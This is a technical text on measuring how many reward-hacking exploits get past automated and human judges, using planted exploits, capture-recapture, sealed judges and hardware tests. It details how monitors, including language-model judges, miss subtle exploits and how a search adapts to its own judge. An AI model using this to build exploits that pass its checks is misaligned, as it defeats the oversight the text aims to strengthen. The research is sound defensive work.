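A screen's own records can't show how many exploits it missed, so estimating that number takes evidence from outside the screen. If a judge never notices when a policy presses too hard, its verdicts look the same whether none of the surviving policies do this or half of them do. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves a version of this for language models trained against an automatic checker. In that setting, a monitor that reads only the training record raises the alarm equally often whether or not the accepted answers include exploits.

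### Planting known exploits

The most direct method is to plant exploits and count how many pass. The designer breaks a working reward function, for example by deleting a penalty or reversing its sign, then trains a policy on it. A broken reward sometimes still produces good behaviour, so the designer keeps only the policies that exploit the flaw. The designer then mixes these into an ordinary batch, and the judge rates them without knowing which policies were planted.

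Suppose the judge rejects 24 of 30 planted exploits, a detection rate of 80%. It also rejects 40 of the search's own candidates as exploits, and closer inspection confirms all 40. If the judge detects unplanted exploits at the same rate, the search produced about 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50 of them, and about 10 passed the screen. With only 30 planted exploits, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 63% to 90%, so the number that passed could be from 4 to 24.

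An average catch rate can hide a kind of exploit that the judge usually misses. If 20 of the planted policies flail and 10 press too hard, a judge that catches all 20 of the first kind but only 4 of the second also scores 80%. The designer should therefore report a rate for each kind. The batch should include some policies known to be honest too, because the odds rule uses the pass rates of both honest and exploiting policies.

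When the simulator can measure a planted fault directly, the designer should check every survivor for it. The planted exploits then stand in for faults that nobody has thought of, and show how often the judge notices something wrong without being told what to look for.

Planted exploits are probably easier to catch than those a search produces, partly because designers tend to plant faults they would recognise. A search also carries forward the exploits that the judge misses, so later ones can be harder to catch. Suppose half of the exploits in the first batch are obvious and the judge catches 95% of them, while the other half are subtle and it catches 20%. The judge catches 57.5% overall, but 94% of the exploits that survive are subtle. If the next batch has the same mix as the survivors, the detection rate falls to 24%, although the judge hasn't changed.

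Language models' detection rates vary similarly from one collection of exploits to another. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) asked language models to find exploits in 5,021 responses from six public datasets. For the four strongest models with results on every dataset, detection rates were 25 to 28 percentage points lower on two datasets of long tool-use transcripts than on the other four. The datasets also differ in tasks, labels and length, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the gap.

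A stronger judge may still miss exploits. In *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026), a capable monitor caught between 6 and 11 of 14 hand-designed exploits, depending on the prompt and conditions, and flagged at most 3 of 35 honest failures. One exploit was to complete extra orders, which inflated the fraction of orders that counted as complete. To recognise it, a monitor has to work out how an action affects the score. Neither using the stronger model nor defining exploits by their effects was enough for unfamiliar cases like this.

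A designer can make the planted set harder by varying the strength of each fault. For the scratching arm, this could mean policies that press with 4, 6, 10, 50 and 3,000 newtons. The detection rate at each level shows how bad a fault must be before the judge notices it. Exploits that earlier searches missed are also worth planting. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* recommends training models to generate new exploits, because a detector tuned to a fixed collection can still miss anything outside it.

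### Comparing two judges

Capture-recapture can estimate how many exploits a reward screen misses if two judges rate the same policies independently. Ecologists use the method to estimate the size of a wild population by marking and releasing some animals, then counting how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), software engineers have long used it to estimate how many defects their inspectors missed.

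Suppose a human rater flags 40 exploits, a VLM flags 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The VLM therefore caught 24 of the rater's 40, or 60%. If it is just as good at catching the exploits that the rater missed, its 30 flags are 60% of the total:

estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50.

The two lists contain 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different exploits, so about four escaped both judges. A standard correction for small samples, Chapman's formula, gives

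(40 + 1) × (30 + 1) ÷ (24 + 1) − 1 = 49.8.

The 95% interval for this estimate is about 44 to 55. The judges have already found 46 exploits, so they may have missed anywhere from zero to nine.

Someone has to confirm each flag first, because false alarms inflate the estimate. If the six policies that only the VLM flagged turn out not to be exploiting the reward, the estimated total is 40 × 24 ÷ 24 = 40, which would mean the rater had already found every exploit.

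The calculation also requires the two judges' catches to be independent across the whole population, a condition set out in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025). Judges rarely meet this condition because some exploits are hard for everyone to catch. Suppose there are 100 exploits. Each judge catches 90% of the easy half and 10% of the hard half, and their mistakes are independent within each half. Each then flags 50 exploits, and 41 appear on both lists. The formula estimates a total of 61. Together the judges found 59, so the estimate implies that they missed two when they actually missed 41.

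Exploits that neither judge can see don't affect the estimate. If a rater catches 80% of 50 exploits and a VLM independently catches 60%, the rater finds 40 and the VLM finds 30, with 24 in common. Adding 5,000 exploits that neither can see would leave all three counts unchanged. The estimate of 50 therefore covers only exploits that these two judges can detect.

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine language-model judges were worth about two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were unrelated. Using a different kind of model may not help much either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models judged 84 items that a specialised decision model had confidently got wrong, and they repeated its error in 218 of 252 verdicts, against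 an expected 121. These experiments used text, but two VLMs watching the same 20 frames of a robot seem at least as likely to miss the same things.

The best remedy is choosing judges that use different evidence. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used capture-recapture to estimate how many of software agents' actions were missing from incomplete logs. The test system repeatedly shut down the programs that relayed the logs, so two of the logs tended to lose the same actions. The estimate from those two logs alone was on average 54 actions too low, in runs of 316 to 353 actions, and its 95% interval contained the true count in only 10 of 277 runs.

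Theodoro then combined the two logs into one list and compared it with a record of what the actions had changed by the end. The interval now contained the true count in 269 of the 277 runs. Integrity checks excluded another 23 runs, and counting all of those as failures gives 269 of 300. A designer with two video judges and a force log can likewise combine the video judges' flags into one list and compare it with the flags from the force log.

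Judges that specialise in different faults cause the opposite error, an overestimate. If a video judge flags 40 exploits, mostly for flailing, and a force check flags 30, mostly for pressing, they might agree on only four. The formula then gives a total of 300, although the two judges have found 66 between them and may have missed very few. The designer can reduce this error by estimating each kind of exploit separately, as long as both judges have some chance of noticing that kind.

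It helps to report how the answer changes if the judges aren't independent. With two lists,

number missed by both = k × (only on list 1) × (only on list 2) ÷ (on both lists),

where k is 1 for independent judges and above 1 if they tend to catch the same exploits. In the first example, this gives k × 16 × 6 ÷ 24, or 4k. If k is 3, the judges missed 12 exploits instead of four. In half of Theodoro's runs with the better pair of records, k was between about 0.8 and 1.3. In the example with easy and hard exploits, k is about 21. The lists don't reveal k, so the designer has to choose a plausible range from knowledge of how the judges work.

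### What zero failures can show

A policy that has passed every check may have no failures left to count. The rule of three then gives an upper limit on the failure rate. If each rollout fails with probability p and the rollouts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n rollouts is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np is 3, so after n clean rollouts the designer can be 95% confident that

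failure rate < 3 ÷ n.

With 300 clean rollouts, the failure rate is below about 1%. A robot that performs the task 1,000 times a day could still fail up to about ten of those times.

The limit applies only to failures that the judge would notice. If the judge catches half of all failing rollouts, the limit on the true failure rate doubles to 2%. If the judge has no force reading, 300 clean videos put no limit on how often the arm presses too hard.

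The rollouts also have to be independent, and simulated ones often aren't. In *Keep or Roll Back?*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to place objects in a basket. When they ran the task six times from the same start state with different random seeds, all six runs ended the same way 93% of the time. A designer who collects 300 rollouts by running six seeds from each of 50 start states may therefore have little more than 50 independent tests, for which the limit is about 6%.

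The same rule applies to other counts. If the judge rejects all 30 planted exploits, it could still miss up to 10% of exploits of that kind. If an expert thoroughly checks 20 of the rewards that passed and finds no exploits, up to about 14% of the rewards that passed could still have one. Finding 300 clean rollouts from one policy provides no evidence about the other rewards that passed.

### A judge outside the search

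A designer can measure how far a search has adapted to its own judge by adding a sealed judge, which is a separate evaluator. The search cannot see or optimise against the sealed judge's data or verdicts, except for the final decision to keep or drop a candidate.

In November 2026, Huang and colleagues tested this idea with a framework called SealedLoop. It selects policies rather than rewards, so its error rates don't carry over directly to a reward screen. In each generation, a policy collects experience and trains further on the examples that the loop's own judge prefers. That judge then compares the new policy with the old one. A sealed judge separately compares the two policies on situations not used in training.

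If the loop reports a larger gain than the sealed judge finds, there are two possible reasons. The loop's judge may be wrong about its own data, or the gain may be real there but fail to carry over to new situations. To separate the two, the researchers calculated the true gain on the loop's own data. Subtracting this quantity and adding it back gives

reported gain − sealed gain = (reported gain − true gain on own data) + (true gain on own data − sealed gain).

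Huang and colleagues call the first bracket judge error and the second the transfer gap. In one set of simulated driving runs, scored from 0 to 1, the reported gain in the first generation exceeded the sealed gain by 0.095. Judge error, the only part that a better judge reduces, accounted for 0.070 of this, and the transfer gap accounted for the other 0.025.

The basket task shows how judge error arises. The loop's judge was a classifier that looked at the final camera images. In one generation, the new policy often stopped at the basket's edge without letting go of the object. In a final image this is easy to mistake for success, and the classifier passed 65 of the policy's 196 failed attempts. Retraining hadn't caused the problem, since the pre-loop classifier gave two of these failures scores of 0.95 and 0.96. Earlier policies had produced fewer failures of this kind, and a test with planted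 exploits could easily have left them out.

The researchers then showed the same failures to four general VLMs and RoboReward-8B, a vision-language model made for scoring robots.

| Judge | Share of the 196 failures accepted |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23% |
| The loop's own classifier | 33% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 34% |
| RoboReward-8B | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 69% |

Qwen3-VL-32B, the judge with the best result, also rejected many more successes than the classifier did. Over all recorded episodes, it accepted 69% of successes and 8% of failures, while the classifier accepted almost all successes and 11% of failures. The pass rate for failures divided by the pass rate for successes is therefore about 0.12 for Qwen3-VL-32B and 0.11 for the classifier. By the odds rule, screening with either would leave about the same mix of successes and failures.

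The driving experiments show the transfer gap. The policies trained on data from Las Vegas, Pittsburgh and Singapore, and the sealed judge tested them in Boston. In the runs that started from a published driving model, a judge that made no errors on the loop's own data would have kept 8 of 15 new policies. All of them did worse in Boston. About 70% of the drop had already appeared on unused recordings from the training cities, so the change of city explains only part of it.

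### How the sealed test decides

SealedLoop runs the old and new policies in the same situation and records the difference in their scores. It repeats this until it has enough evidence or reaches a limit on the number of pairs. An ordinary 95% interval isn't suitable because someone who checks it after every pair and stops as soon as it looks favourable will be wrong more than 5% of the time.

The test avoids this with a calculation based on betting. Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets against the claim that the average difference is some value m. The odds are fair if the claim is true, so the gambler's expected wealth stays at 1, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If the gambler's wealth reaches 20, the test rules out m. The values it hasn't ruled out form an interval that remains valid however often someone checks it.

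SealedLoop keeps the new policy if the whole interval is above zero. It goes back to the old one if the whole interval is below zero or the test reaches its limit undecided. The chance of keeping a new policy that is no better than the old one is at most 5% per decision.

Huang and colleagues checked the test on 76 pairs of driving policies whose true result on the full sealed data they knew. It accepted 11 of the 12 real gains, none of the 59 losses, and none of the five pairs that were nearly equal. By the rule of three, accepting none of 59 losses is consistent with an error rate of up to about 5%. The evidence is weaker than 59 unrelated tests would be, because related policies appear in many of the pairs.

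A simpler test can use less data if the designer fixes the amount in advance. A single check of an ordinary bootstrap interval over 50 driving logs accepted 10.8 of the 12 gains on average and used 22% of the data, compared with 11.2 gains and 53% for the sequential test. Checking the bootstrap after every ten logs instead accepted 5.9% of comparisons with no real gain, more than twice the intended 2.5%.

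A cautious test can also miss some improvements. In a driving loop that the researchers designed to make real progress, the score rose from 0.638 to 0.674 when the sealed test decided which changes to accept, compared with 0.649 when the loop's own judge decided. The score reached 0.689 with a test on the true scores from the loop's own data, because that test accepted small gains that the sealed test left undecided.

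A sealed judge still needs evidence that can reveal exploits, such as the simulator's record of success in the basket task or the contact and track limits in the Gran Turismo study. Sealing a second video rater would stop the search from tuning rewards to that rater's judgments, but the rater still wouldn't detect excess force.

### Budgeting a sealed judge

Each decision from a sealed judge gives the search a little information, since the search can build on a candidate that passes and try something else when one fails. After enough decisions, the surviving candidates may suit the particular situations in the sealed test.

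The safest solution is to use new situations each time. In the basket task, Huang and colleagues prepared 10,000 start conditions and used up to 1,000 new ones per generation. If each decision has a 5% chance of error, the chance of at least one error in five decisions is at most 25%. To keep that total to at most 5%, the designer can run each of the five tests with a 1% chance of error.

In the driving experiments, every generation used the same frozen data from Boston, and the loop received one decision per generation. In the worst case, the search can submit one candidate before the first decision, either of two before the second, depending on the first decision, and any of four before the third. Over K decisions, this makes 2^K − 1 possible candidates, and the test has to be reliable for all of them.

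| Number of decisions | Error rate per test, new data each time | Error rate per test, same data each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 1% | 0.16% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.005% |

These rates keep the total chance of error below 5%. An ordinary search would probably do much less damage than the worst case, but the table shows why small amounts of feedback can add up.

The penalty is far smaller if the search stops at the first candidate that passes. The only possible history before each decision is then a series of rejections, so there are just K possible candidates and the rates for new data are sufficient. This works only if the search receives nothing except the verdict, because a score or an explanation would create many more possible histories.

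New data doesn't help with exploits that the sealed judge tends to miss. If the judge has a 10% chance of passing each exploit, and the search submits ten different exploits, there is a 65% chance that at least one gets through. The designer should therefore set the number of submissions before the search begins and use the sealed judge only for finalists.

If the designer uses the sealed judge's findings to repair a reward, the repaired reward needs a new sealed test.

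### Changing the conditions

A reward may also look good because the search used only one learning algorithm, training length or set of scenes. The designer should train new policies on the winning reward with at least one other algorithm, since even experts can overfit a reward to one algorithm. At least one run should be longer than the final training run, to check whether an exploit appears later.

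Training several times with different random seeds also helps. If a flawed reward leads to an exploit in 30% of training runs, a single run has a 70% chance of missing it, while five runs have a 17% chance of all missing it.

Running the existing policy in a new scene shows whether its behaviour carries over, but a policy trained only in a bedroom could fail in a kitchen even if the reward is fine. Training a new policy in the new scene shows whether the reward still encourages the right behaviour.

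A policy's apparent gains can shrink considerably when it is tested in a changed setup. In the basket task, the final policies from the runs with a sealed judge improved their success rate by an average of 18 percentage points on the usual start states, but by only 6 points when Huang and colleagues moved and rotated the target object.

Real hardware is the hardest test, because policies can exploit errors in a simulator's physics. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) adapted Eureka to write rewards for real robots. They asked GPT-4 for a reward that would make a four-legged robot run at 2 metres per second. One version of the prompt also asked for safe and steady movement. The table compares the two resulting policies, both trained without randomised physics.

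| Prompt for the reward | Speed in simulation | Speed on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Speed only | 1.83 m/s | 0.0 m/s |
| Speed, with safety instructions | 1.70 m/s | 1.21 m/s |

A screen that ranked the two rewards by simulated speed would have chosen the one that failed. The policy trained on that reward ran with three feet and a hip dragging on the ground, and the real robot fell on its face at the starting line. The reward had terms for speed, smooth actions and body rotation, but not for torso height. The safer reward multiplied the speed term by terms for height, orientation, joint limits and smoothness, so the robot couldn't get much reward by running fast in a bad posture.

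The dragging gait was visible in simulation, so a person watching the video might well have rejected it before anyone tried it on a robot. This case shows that a hardware test can expose problems that a score misses, but not how often hardware tests expose exploits that a careful rater would approve.

A failure on hardware doesn't always mean that the reward is bad. Ma and colleagues also kept the safer reward and changed the ranges over which the simulator randomised friction, motor strength and other physical properties during training. With two poorly chosen sets of ranges, 15 of 16 policies moved jerkily and dangerously, and many immediately triggered the robot's motor protection. With better ranges, policies trained on the same reward averaged 1.66 metres per second. To test the reward, the designer has to keep everything else the same, as in the table.

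A comparison on hardware can also favour a policy that is still unusable. Huang and colleagues tested two versions of a published driving model on a full-size van, with a safety driver who didn't know which version was driving. The version with the higher simulated score got further in all six pairs of drives on the main route, by about 10 metres on average. But neither version completed the curve, and the safety driver had to stop every drive. The designer should therefore set a minimum standard before the test, as well as comparing the candidates.

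The first hardware test of the scratching arm should use a dummy arm with pressure sensors under the skin, so the designer can compare the measured force with the simulator's log before the robot touches a patient.
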